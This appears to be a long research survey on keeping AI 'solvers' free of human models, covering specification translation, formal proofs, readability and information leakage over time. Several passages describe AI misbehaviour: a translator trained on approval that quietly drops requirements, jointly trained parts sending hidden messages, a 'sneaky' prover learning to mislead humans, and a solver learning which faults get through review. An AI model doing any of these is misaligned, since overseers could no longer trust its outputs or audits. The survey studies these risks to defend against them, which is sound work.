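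Most of the faulty programs Astrogator accepted would have worked on a differently configured computer, such as one that already had a certain user account. It lists such assumptions, so a user could reject them. Seven others did more than the user wanted. Some of these restarted the computer every time, although the user had asked for a restart only if necessary. The query specified when to restart but didn't forbid restarting at other times.

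These results show that a checker can work with readable queries. The researchers wrote all the queries themselves and left automatic translation to future work, so the results don't show whether users can spot a wrong query.

### How much should the translator formalize?

Lahiri uses the term "intent formalization" for turning an informal request into specifications that a program can check. A translator doesn't always have to produce a complete specification. Suppose somebody asks for a program to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], it might keep one 2 and return [1, 2, 3, 4], or drop both and return [1, 3, 4]. Lahiri describes four levels at which a translator could settle this:

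- **A test** gives the right answer for one list.
- **A code contract** states a condition that the computer checks whenever the program runs, such as that every number in the result appears exactly once in the original list.
- **A logical contract** states conditions precisely enough for a verifier to prove that they hold for every possible list.
- **A domain-specific language** describes the task so completely that software can generate the program from the description.

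Tests are the easiest specifications for users to check, but a solver can satisfy a test without doing the task. A program that always returns [1, 3, 4] would pass the test above. Stronger specifications exclude more wrong answers but give users more to read.

There is evidence that AI can write specifications at several of these levels. In one experiment, conditions written by language models caught about one in eight real bugs in a collection of Java programs, including some that an established tool had missed. At the most complete level, a system called 3DGen translated written standards for 20 types of network message into a formal language. Other software then used these translations to generate provably correct programs for reading the messages. Those standards already described the formats in detail, but a translator would have much less detail to work from in a hospital's request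 for a quiet fan.

### Translating back into English

The translator could also explain the finished specification in ordinary language, but a fluent explanation can hide the error it is supposed to reveal. If the translator leaves "always" out of a formula and then summarizes the intended formula instead of the one it wrote, the summary may still contain "always". It would be better to give the formula to a second translator that hasn't seen the request, then ask the user to compare its description with what they wanted.

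An accurate translation may not be enough either. In the capture-the-flag experiment, replacing the symbols with English did not significantly improve people's judgments. Siu and colleagues also cite earlier research that found experts in the specification language Z reasoned less strictly when a specification mentioned real things, because they relied on what they knew about those things. A hospital engineer who reads "the alarm sounds when the filter is clogged" might assume the alarm works like a normal one and overlook other behavior the rule permits.

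Neither study tested explanations from current language models, which can add examples and answer questions. Such explanations may help more than a literal translation does, but a better explanation is also more persuasive when it is wrong.

### Asking about examples

A translator can ask the user about a case where two interpretations give different results, instead of explaining a specification. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a system that does this for short programs. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests. TiCoder runs every program on every test, then shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly.

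One request was for a program that recognizes lowercase letters joined with an underscore. TiCoder might ask whether the program should accept "aa_bb_cc". If the user wants exactly two groups of letters and answers no, TiCoder discards every program that accepts three.

Fifteen programmers tried this on three tasks, using a different version of the tool for each. They had to decide which, if any, of up to five programs was correct.

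| Help from the tool | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| No questions | 40% |
| Yes-or-no questions about examples | 84% |
| Questions where users supplied the right output | 64% |

The improvement to 64 percent was not statistically significant. Supplying an answer was harder than recognizing one. For a program that finds the smallest missing number, counting from 0, the right answer for [1, 2, 4, 6] is 0. Everyone who saw this answer accepted it, but half of those who had to supply an answer wrote 3. After a mistake like this, TiCoder discards all the correct programs, so Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting users skip a question.

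This is the best evidence that users can correct a translator, but it comes from a small study of people who could already program. The method also works only if the translator's candidates include the specification the user meant. Three well-chosen questions can identify it among eight equally likely candidates, but if it is missing, the same questions will lead to a wrong one.

For a domain-restricted AI, the user's answers would stay with the translator. The solver would receive only the final specification, which could still reveal something about the user.

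### Has the danger only moved?

The translator has the knowledge that the solver's builders wanted to avoid. Kumar and Garrabrant set the condition that no system with a human model should specify the tasks, which would exclude such an AI translator.

Their concern about approval applies directly to the translator. Suppose developers train the translator on ratings from hospital staff, who get annoyed when the solver can't find a fan that meets their specification. The translator might learn to leave out the limit on noise at low speed, because specifications without it are easier to meet and the staff never notice it is missing. The solver would then design a noisy fan without knowing anything about the staff, and the checker would accept it.

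The solver's ignorance still has some value in this case, because engineers can audit the design fairly independently by inspecting the fan itself. The translator can influence the design only through the specification, which people can read. This advantage shrinks if the translator also chooses which designs people see, because it could select the ones that look best.

A specification can also be much shorter than the work it governs. An AI system called Gauss produced about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify proofs about the densest way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. A mathematician can find out what those proofs establish by reading only the final statements and the definitions behind them. Reviewers could use the time saved to look for mistakes by the translator.

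The separation has to extend to training. If developers rewarded both the translator and the solver for satisfying users, the two could learn to behave like a single system with a model of people. Parts trained together might also learn to send each other messages hidden in harmless-looking details.

Supporters of the design can reply that the translator does not need the solver's abilities. It could be a person, a tool that handles only one subject, or a much weaker AI.

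A human translator meets Kumar and Garrabrant's condition without giving any AI system a model of humans, but skilled people are expensive and also make mistakes. Human translators make the most sense for a few important tasks, such as the six Olympiad problems. Even in 2026, *LEAP*, a paper on another theorem-proving system, acknowledges four people for formalizing one of its sets of contest problems.

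A narrow translator could be limited to a language like Astrogator's, which has a short list of actions that users can read. It would have few ways to express anything harmful or misleading. But somebody has to build the language and keep its database up to date. Astrogator rejected 39 correct programs, mainly because its description of the computers was too simple. For example, it recognized only one of two valid locations for the same program.

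### Can a weak translator state hard problems?

Stating a problem can be much easier than solving it. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has been unsolved since 1742, but a beginner could write it in Lean. GPT-4 translated many planning tasks that it couldn't solve. A weak translator can be enough when the request is complete and the formal language has a term for everything the request mentions.

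User answers can make up for some of a translator's weakness. Fakhoury and colleagues also tested TiCoder with simulated users who always answered correctly. After a single question, a smaller model sometimes came close to the accuracy of a much larger one. But real users make mistakes, and they can answer only the questions the translator asks.

Hard problems cause trouble here because translating them can require knowledge of the subject. When Aristotle worked on Problem 728, the published wording was vague and nobody was sure how Erdős had meant it. Choosing a sensible version required knowing enough mathematics to see that some readings were too easy to be interesting. A hospital's translator would likewise need to know that bearings wear out before it could ask how the fan should sound after a month.

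Stronger solvers find more loopholes, so the translator would have to improve along with the solver to anticipate them. Using the solver to search a draft specification for strange designs would also help here, because the ward manager could look at the designs and explain why she would never put one over a patient's bed.

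## How can people use answers they can check but not understand?

Suppose the solver designs a fan with oddly twisted blades, and a checker confirms that it meets every limit in the hospital's specification. The checker provides only that assurance. The engineers may also want to understand why the blades have that shape, so that they can repair the fan or reuse the idea. And they need to know what else the fan does, such as whether its motor disturbs a heart monitor. In mathematics, assurance alone is often enough to make an answer usable, because a proof, unlike a machine, has few side effects.

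### A proof too long to read

Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if *a*² + *b*² = *c*², as 3, 4 and 5 do. Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether the positive whole numbers can be split into two groups so that neither group contains a complete triple. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that no such split exists. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be split this way, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 can't.

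A computer can check a split of the first 7,824 numbers into two groups in a second. The other half of the result is that no split of the first 7,825 works, which needs a proof because it covers every possible split. Heule and colleagues used a true-or-false variable for each number to represent which group it was in. For 3, 4 and 5, one rule requires at least one of them to be in the first group, and another requires at least one to be in the second. They divided the problem into a million cases, and a logic solver running on 800 processor cores ruled them all out in about two days. The resulting proof takes up almost 200 terabytes.

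A much smaller problem shows how a simple program can check such a record. These four rules, in the DIMACS format, can't all hold:

```
p cnf 2 4
1 2 0
1 -2 0
-1 2 0
-1 -2 0
```

A proof of this needs two lines:

```
1 0
0
```

The first line is the claim that variable 1 must be true. The checker tests this by assuming variable 1 is false. The first rule then forces variable 2 to be true and the second forces it to be false, so the assumption fails and the checker accepts the line. The second line is the claim that the rules now contradict each other. With variable 1 true, the third rule forces variable 2 to be true and the fourth forces it to be false, so the checker accepts this line too.

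The large proof works in much the same way, but its format also allows some steps that don't follow directly from the rules, as long as they can't make a solvable problem unsolvable.

*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check by a program that its developers had proved correct. They generated the proof again, adding detail that made it easier to check but expanded it from 175 to 389 terabytes. The checker never used more than 67 megabytes of memory, but checking the million cases took 2,608 days of processor time, compared with 508 for finding the proof. The result still depends on whether the rules represent the original problem correctly.

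Heule and colleagues describe proofs of this kind as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view. The proof establishes that 7,825 is the limit but doesn't explain why. The researchers suspect that a limit also exists for any larger number of groups. A proof that people understood might have suggested how to show this.

The proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, had the opposite problem. Mathematicians built it and understood its plan, but they couldn't be sure of the details. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, twelve referees spent four years on the 1998 proof and said they were 99 percent certain of it. Thomas Hales, one of its two creators, then led a project that finished checking it by machine in 2014.

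### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems and that the average result took roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Many but not all of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs. The mathematician Melissa Lee says in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that 300 of the main results have formal proofs, by OpenAI's count. A company representative said that about half the results were released without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

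OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* explains that the error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* says the three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs. Lean would not have accepted an argument that depended on a wrong sign, so this is a small example of how a checker can help.

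Some of the papers with Lean proofs were still almost unreadable. One claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof had a Lean certificate but apparently no human had understood it. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for years, found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". The proof relies on a strange recursive construction unlike those specialists had been studying, and the paper's citations are often irrelevant. Lee quotes a senior colleague who said he would have thrown the paper on one of his favorite problems straight into the bin if a journal had sent it to him.

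A formal proof and the paper published with it can also contain different arguments. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, with both a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the two do not correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is still proved, but a mathematician who reads the paper to learn why it is true is studying an argument that Lean has not checked.

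The model writes papers in English, so it has evidently learned from human writing, and none of this unreadability comes from a lack of knowledge about people. Even a system that has learned a lot about people can produce text that experts can't follow. Builders who keep such knowledge out of a solver therefore lose less readability than one might think, at least compared with a general-purpose model that nobody has taught to explain itself.

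### What mathematicians want from a proof

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that solving problems without human understanding produces "dead logical artifacts". They made a similar case with Alan Perlis in 1979. In their view, a theorem counts as true only after people have read, criticized and generalized it, and absorbed it into their work. This process depends on limited human attention, which hundreds of unexamined manuscripts use up.

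A result from the following month makes the claim about truth harder to defend. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, volunteers had confirmed four things, which the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists:

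- The formal statement is right. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts had examined it.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people reported.
- The code proves exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
- The proof is valid, according to Lean's kernel and several other checkers written in different programming languages.

Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming set theory is sound. The communities declared "full confidence" in a result that no person had read through. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, Alpöge doesn't yet understand all of the proof's arguments. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

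DeMillo and Lipton are more convincing about what happens after a proof has been checked. Mathematicians can use a certified theorem in further work without understanding its proof, but they can't apply the proof's ideas elsewhere. Aaronson expects people who understood the new ideas in OpenAI's papers would find many other uses for them, though he adds that anyone who is content to could leave the understanding to AI too.

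OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture removed technical difficulties from the work of Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, but he doubts that anyone understands it. Nobody had finished checking it either, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays the Financial Times. A researcher can build on an unexplained theorem fairly safely once a checker has accepted it. Before that, errors in its proof could carry over into any later result that uses the theorem, as happened with the three withdrawn manuscripts. Kim's supervisor, Ana Caraiani, thinks mathematics has always aimed at building and understanding structures, so a proof that doesn't explain why a result is true leaves much of the work undone.

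A domain-restricted AI that returned only certified theorems would still be useful to people who need the theorem but not the ideas behind it. For example, an engineer who needs to know that a control program can never open two valves at once does not need an elegant explanation of why.

### When the specification covers only part of the machine

Engineers rarely get a specification as complete as the statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described an example in the 1996 paper *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*. He wanted a circuit to tell a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone, and he used a search method modeled on evolution instead of designing it himself. A computer generated random settings for 100 cells of a reconfigurable chip, tested each set on the chip itself, and combined and altered the best ones to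 produce the next generation. It scored each set by how clearly the output voltage differed between the two tones.

Thompson gave the circuit no clock. Engineers normally use a clock to make all parts of a digital circuit change in step, which lets them ignore what happens between ticks. After a few thousand generations, the circuit separated the tones almost perfectly, even though 100 cells without a clock seemed too few for the job.

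To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson fixed cells at constant values. Many made no difference, but some affected the output even though no wiring connected them to it, so they must have influenced the rest of the circuit by an unintended physical route, perhaps through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit worked less well when he moved it to another part of the same chip, and it was reliable only across a temperature range of about 10 degrees Celsius. Thompson and Paul Layzell later explained more of its behavior, but did not fully explain how it measured the length of a pulse.

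The search program met its specification without any information about people, including the habits that make human designs understandable. Engineers divide circuits into modules and use clocks partly because they would otherwise lose track of what a circuit does. A solver that doesn't follow these practices may find better designs, but they will often be harder to explain.

Radio-frequency chips are a more recent example. Engineers usually build the metal structures on these chips from a small set of familiar shapes. In 2024, Karahan, Liu and colleagues at Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras published *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives and integrated circuits*. They trained a neural network to predict how almost any pattern of metal would affect a signal, much faster than a full electromagnetic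 simulation can. A search program then used those predictions to find, in minutes, patterns with the required behavior.

The designs look like random blotches. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work, has said that they can outperform conventional designs even though humans can't really understand them. He has warned that the method sometimes produces faulty designs that people have to correct. The team tested its designs with simulations and measurements of manufactured chips.

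The lack of explanation is less worrying here than in Thompson's circuit because the physics of metal and electromagnetic waves is well known. An independent simulation can predict what a given pattern will do, even if nobody can say why it beats a simpler one. Thompson's circuit depended on physical details that no standard model of the chip included. In both cases, though, the tests covered only the conditions and quantities that somebody chose to measure. A chip that meets its signal requirements may still overheat in a crowded device where nobody tested it.

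### Training a solver to be clear

Rewarding the solver for answers that people can follow would give it a model of humans, just as training on approval does, because it would be trained on what people find clear.

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) tested a way to make language models' solutions easier to follow, using little human feedback. The researchers first trained a strong model only to get the right answers to grade-school arithmetic problems with known answers. Its written solutions became harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes judging them as they did judging solutions from a less optimized model.

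The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover earned reward for solutions that the verifier accepted, correct ones in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers used the known answers to train the verifier to better tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, including the new ones. Over several rounds, people became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, even though the training had measured how convincing a solution was only by whether the verifier accepted it.

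The helpful prover, trained to be clear as well as correct, gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained only for correctness. The researchers call this loss a legibility tax.

The sneaky role matters more for domain-restricted AI. People became less accurate at judging the sneaky solutions as training went on. The prover learned to mislead both the verifier and people, even though no person had rated anything during training. This may be because both models had learned from human text, and so had standards similar to ours. Or some errors may be hard for any limited reader to find, human or not. If so, a solver could get better at hiding errors from people even if it had learned nothing specific about people.

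In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose examined 14 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When there was no pressure to keep this reasoning clear, reinforcement learning often made it hard to read, even though the final answers were clear. The unreadable parts still helped the models answer correctly, since accuracy fell by 53 percent when the models could use only the readable parts.

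Some aspects of a proof's readability do not depend on people. A developer could reward a solver for proofs made of short steps that a weak automatic prover can verify, with none repeated or unused. This reward might remove much of what makes a long proof tedious, and it would teach the solver nothing about human taste if the weak prover had never been trained on human text.

A proof that people can check but not understand would not tell them why the theorem is true. Letovsky (2026) approaches this problem from software in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*. For a thesis in the 1980s, he analyzed what programmers said aloud while they worked on existing code, and he also modeled understanding as the recognition of recurring motifs. If understanding a proof is similar, a good explanation has to use patterns its readers already know. A number theorist and a student know different patterns,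 so a solver needs to know something about the reader to choose them well.

### Leaving the solver alone

Developers can avoid this problem by working on the answer after the solver has finished, provided that readers' reactions never return to the solver.

A program can rewrite an answer by fixed rules, such as deleting unused steps, merging duplicates or replacing a twisted blade with the simplest shape that still passes, and the checker can then test the new version. The solver learns nothing about people from this. But a shorter proof isn't necessarily clearer, because fixed rules can't identify the steps a reader would find illuminating. Heule and colleagues compressed their proof from almost 200 terabytes to a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can rebuild the full proof. At 3,000 characters a page, the certificate would still fill about 23 million pages.

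**A separate AI system can explain the answer.** Mathematicians already use general-purpose AI this way. Moshkovitz asked GPT-6 Astra what one component of the Unique Games proof guaranteed, and it assembled an answer from claims scattered across the paper. According to a post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a reader asked Claude to rewrite the whole proof and got a better-written version. But the explanation may be wrong, or may describe a different argument, as with the Navier–Stokes paper.

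In mathematics, the explainer can write its outline as a series of smaller formal theorems, and the checker can confirm that each one is true and that together they prove the result. Readers then know that the argument is sound, so it hardly matters whether the solver reasoned the same way.

In engineering, it matters a great deal whether an explanation is correct. An explanation based on the wiring of Thompson's circuit would have been wrong about how the circuit worked, because it would have left out the unconnected cells. Engineers would have to test such an explanation by experiment, for instance by disabling a part it leaves out and measuring whether the circuit's behavior changes.

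People could use transparency tools to inspect the solver itself. These tools might reveal what it discovered about airflow or prime numbers, which could be more useful than any single answer. Hubinger describes a similar proposal, called microscope AI, in which people study a trained model to learn from it instead of letting it act. He also reports Chris Olah's view that inspection gives developers a chance to discard a bad model and start again. Hubinger doubts that such tools would catch a model that was actively trying to trick them. A solver that doesn't model humans should be worse at this kind of deception.

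People can see every part of a system without understanding it. Thompson could read the setting of every cell in his circuit and chose the inputs himself, but he did not fully understand how it worked. Transparency tools may similarly reveal that a solver uses a concept with no counterpart in human engineering, and people would have to learn that concept before they could use it to explain anything.

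One option is to accept only answers whose effects are fully specified. Proofs nearly meet this condition, but they can still have side effects. Lean source files can run malicious code on the computer that opens them, so the volunteers who verified the Riemann proof ran their checkers on an exported version that could not run code.

When the answer is a machine design, engineers can restrict the solver to parts whose behavior they know. Requiring a clock and standard digital components would have excluded Thompson's circuit, and limiting radio chips to familiar shapes would exclude the designs that made the new method worthwhile. The restriction gives up some performance in return for fewer surprises. The loss depends on the field, and nobody seems to have measured it across a range of tasks.

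A less drastic option is to widen the tests. Thompson later evolved circuits on several chips at different temperatures at once, so a design could succeed only if it didn't depend on the peculiarities of one chip. The hospital could similarly run several copies of the fan for a month in an empty ward, next to a heart monitor, in both hot and cold weather. This would reveal worn bearings, but it would reveal interference with the monitor only if somebody had thought to include one in the test.

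## How much do queries and choices reveal over time?

A hospital that used a fan solver for years might send it hundreds of specifications and look through thousands of designs. The solver could learn about people from its tasks and from the designs people chose. People could also keep choosing designs that only looked good, which would leave the hospital with bad fans even if the solver had learned nothing. Resetting the solver can limit what it learns but doesn't change how people choose.

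### Adding up the bits

Let *H* stand for the facts about people that a solver might learn, and let *Q*₁ to *Q*ₙ stand for the queries and choices it sees, in order. The chain rule of information theory gives the total:

*I*(*H*; *Q*₁…*Q*ₙ) = Σ *I*(*H*; *Q*ᵢ | *Q*₁…*Q*ᵢ₋₁).

Each term counts only the information a query adds to the earlier ones. For example, one purchase by the buyer who cares mainly about either noise or cost revealed about 0.53 bits. If the same buyer chooses between a quiet fan and a cheap one again, the second purchase adds about 0.21 bits and a third adds about 0.12. The total can never exceed one bit, because the buyer has only two possible priorities.

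A choice among *k* answers reveals at most log₂ *k* bits, so 1,000 choices among eight answers reveal at most 3,000 bits. This information reaches the solver only if someone reports which answers people chose or a later query reveals it. For example, a request for spare parts might show which fan the hospital bought.

The real figure is usually far lower than 3,000. If the hospital always buys the cheapest fan, and the solver can already predict this, another purchase gives it no new information. If engineers pick at random among eight equally good fans, their choice gives the solver three bits, but none of them are about people. If only one fan fits behind an awkward duct, the choice mostly reveals the shape of the duct.

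A few bits can still matter, because ten are enough to single out one of 1,024 possibilities. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, sampled 1,000 people from an old Netflix dataset of film ratings. They gave an AI agent a few of one person's ratings and their dates, with errors added to both, and asked it to find that person's full record. An agent running GPT-5 found the right record 79 percent of the time with two ratings and 99 percent of the time with eight. However, the agent had all 1,000 records to search, and two film ratings would not have identified anybody without them.

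### Selection without learning

Suppose the operators reset the solver after every job and never report what people chose. The solver returns eight fans each time, and the engineers buy the one they like best. The fans the hospital owns will then differ from the fans the solver typically designs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this difference, and for the best of *n* answers it is at most

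ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

The result is in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. For eight fans, the limit is 2.08 − 0.875, or about 1.2 nats.

In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024), Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved that this formula, which many papers on language models have treated as exact, is only an upper limit. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Selection can at most make the better answer certain, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples people choose from. With eight samples, it is 0.67. The formula is more accurate when the same answer rarely appears twice, which is likely for fan designs. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same limit and limits for related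 measures.

Two other limits are easier to interpret. Beirami and colleagues show that the best of *n* answers, as judged by whoever is choosing, beats a single random answer at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time, which is 89 percent for eight answers. The chooser's standard may not be the right one. Selection also can't make a fault more than *n* times as common, because the chosen fan is one of the *n* that the solver offered.

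Suppose 1 percent of the solver's fans have thin blades that look sleek but crack within a year, and engineers always choose a sleek fan if they see one. With eight fans to choose from, about 7.7 percent of the fans they buy will crack. With 1,000 to choose from, almost all of them will. A longer list is more likely to include both an excellent fan and one that only looks excellent. If sleek blades lasted longer, the same habit would improve the hospital's fans.

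### Rejecting and rebuilding

Developers also select among solvers when they reject and rebuild systems whose flaws they notice. This favours systems whose flaws people miss, a bias that Kumar and Garrabrant call "outer-loop optimisation" in *Thoughts on Human Models*.

The size of this effect depends mainly on the ratio of sound systems to systems with hidden faults. Suppose each rebuilt version is independent of the last, and 50 percent of versions are sound, 10 percent have a fault the auditors miss, and the other 40 percent have a fault they catch. If the team rebuilds until a version passes, that version has about a 17 percent chance of having a hidden fault, however many rounds it takes. If only 1 percent of versions were sound and 1 percent had a hidden fault, the chance would be 50 percent.

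Real versions are not independent, which could help or hurt. Engineers who find the cause of a fault may also remove related faults they never noticed, but if they fix only the symptom, they may turn a visible fault into a hidden one.

Kumar and Garrabrant compare a system that models humans to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past exams, which makes a high score weaker evidence that the student knows the subject. Outer-loop selection is like a school that never shows students past exams but keeps only those who pass. This pressure is weaker because it acts only between versions of a system, not throughout training.

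A pass/fail record of audits also contains little information. If a team runs up to 20 audits and stops at the first version that passes, there are only 21 possible outcomes, because the first pass can come on any of the 20 audits or never. The record therefore contains at most log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits. A detailed bug report can contain far more, and some of that information may reach the solver if developers use the report to write new training tasks.

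### Technical writing can identify its author

A solver that gets no data about people's choices still receives their specifications. Of the kinds of writing that researchers have studied for traces of the author, computer code is probably the closest to a formal specification.

Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, trained language models on code from 463 known developers and tested whether they could identify who had written other samples. The best model was right 98 to 100 percent of the time on entries to the programming contest Google Code Jam. It was right 74 percent of the time on short solutions to LeetCode practice problems by 198 people, where guessing would succeed about 0.5 percent of the time.

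Longer samples were much easier to attribute. On the LeetCode problems, the best model identified the author of half the samples of up to 50 tokens, and all of those between 2,001 and 4,000. It did worse when a problem left programmers little freedom. For example, most C++ programmers tested whether a number is a power of two in nearly the same way, and the models often confused them with one another. A fan specification of three numbers should reveal even less about its author's style.

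People's requests to AI systems can identify them too. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) studied developers' conversations with AI coding agents. They removed usernames, file paths and web links, which left a median of 58 words per conversation. They compared each conversation with older ones whose authors they knew. They correctly matched at least one conversation for 50 to 75 percent of about 30 known users, at a setting that wrongly matched 10 percent of unknown users. For general conversations with chatbots, they matched at most about 10 percent of known users. Developers may be easier to recognize because they return to the same project, so the subject of a request could identify them as much as the wording does.

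A description of scientific work can reveal who did it. Anthropic published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent web access and profiles of 33 of these scientists who had discussed their past research. The team judged that the agent identified nine correctly and two incorrectly. It gave no name for the other 22.

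Language models can also infer personal traits that people haven't stated. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to infer the age and sex of 208 Reddit users from their comments, and the model was right 84.6 percent of the time. On an artificial dataset with eight traits, including income and occupation, it was right 86.7 percent of the time. For a typical Reddit user, the evidence it cited came from about 3 percent of the comments. Those comments alone were enough for a correct answer 51.9 percent of the time, compared with 7.5 percent for the same number of random comments. Messages can therefore reveal little on average even though a few reveal a great deal.

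### What could an isolated solver recognize?

Most of these results come from language models that already had a lot of information about people. Inferring someone's age from a comment about university deadlines requires information about how old students usually are, and naming a scientist from a description of an experiment requires published papers to search. A solver trained only on simulated airflow would have neither the information about students nor the papers.

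A domain-restricted AI might still recognize that two requests came from the same person. Dipongkor and colleagues tested an older type of neural network that learned only from the labeled code, with no earlier training on other text or code. On the LeetCode problems, it identified the author 32 percent of the time, far less often than the language models but far more often than chance. It was right 94 percent of the time on a set of Java programs by 74 people, and 97 percent of the time on another set by 39 people.

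Matching records doesn't require knowledge of people either. Ko and colleagues compared their agents with an older program that used fixed rules to match film ratings. The program identified the right person 56 to 60 percent of the time from two ratings and about 98 percent from eight.

An isolated solver could use either method only if it could compare a request with something, such as earlier requests labeled by customer. It might then learn that customer 17 leaves wide gaps around motors and usually relaxes the noise limit after a failed attempt. It would not know customer 17's name, or even that customer 17 was a person. This knowledge is still a human model, because it predicts what somebody will do. It is probably harmless if it only helps the solver choose a gap, but riskier if customer 17 also reviews the designs and the solver has learned which faults get through review.

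There is little evidence on how much a series of revisions would reveal. *Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry* (2026), a survey of research from 2012 to 2025, found that most studies analyze only code style. Few also use behavioral data, such as records of how the code developed, which are closer to what a solver with a memory would see.

### What memory and retraining add

If the solver keeps a memory between jobs, the sum in the chain rule must include everything the solver has received since the memory began. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) similarly notes that leakage of personal traits can accumulate over repeated interactions with language models. Retraining on old jobs has a more lasting effect because it puts the information into the solver itself, and resetting to the latest version can't remove it. One customer's habits could then affect every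 other customer's designs.

Adaptive data analysis is the study of what goes wrong when people choose new questions after seeing the answers to earlier ones. The same mathematics shows how a solver could combine verdicts that each reveal almost nothing. Suppose a reviewer has a fixed preference on each of 1,000 yes-or-no details of a fan, and the solver cannot predict any of them. The solver submits a fan with random details and is told only whether the reviewer likes more than half of them. After one verdict, its best guess about the reviewer's preference on any one detail is right about 51 percent of the time.

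After a reviewer has judged 1,000 random fans, the solver can guess the reviewer's tastes by majority vote. Each fan the reviewer liked counts as a vote for its details, and each fan the reviewer disliked counts as a vote against them. The majority will be right on about 79 percent of the details. A fan built from these guesses would almost certainly please this reviewer, whether or not it was a good fan. A reviewer with unrelated tastes would like only about half of its details, so it helps to have the final audit done by people whose verdicts the solver has never received.

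Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for limiting what a computation reveals about one person. It requires that changing one person's data never changes the probability of any result by more than a fixed factor, written *e*^ε. For instance, operators could secretly reverse each yes-or-no verdict with probability 1/4 before passing it to the solver. The solver would then receive "yes" with probability 3/4 if the reviewer approves a fan and 1/4 if the reviewer rejects it. The factor is therefore three, and the verdict reveals at most 0.19 bits instead of one.

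Repetition weakens this protection because the factors multiply. The limit is nine after two verdicts from the same reviewer, and 59,049 (3¹⁰) after ten. More careful calculations can give a lower limit when each verdict reveals very little, but it still rises with every verdict.

Differential privacy also has a different goal from domain restriction. It hides facts about individuals while letting researchers learn about the group, but a solver's builders may want to withhold general knowledge about people too. A solver could receive data from 10,000 patients, with each patient's privacy fully protected, and still learn that people generally find high-pitched noise unpleasant.

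### Resets, standard wording, fixed lists and budgets

Resets stop information from building up between jobs, unless something brings it back. If an engineer uploads last year's fan design as a starting point, the file contains the results of last year's choices. A single job with hundreds of revisions can also reveal a lot before any reset. One commenter on Paul Christiano's post *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* suggests looking into AI designs that forget a given subject no matter how often people tell them about it. Such an AI would need a way to recognize the subject, which a reset doesn't need because it erases everything.

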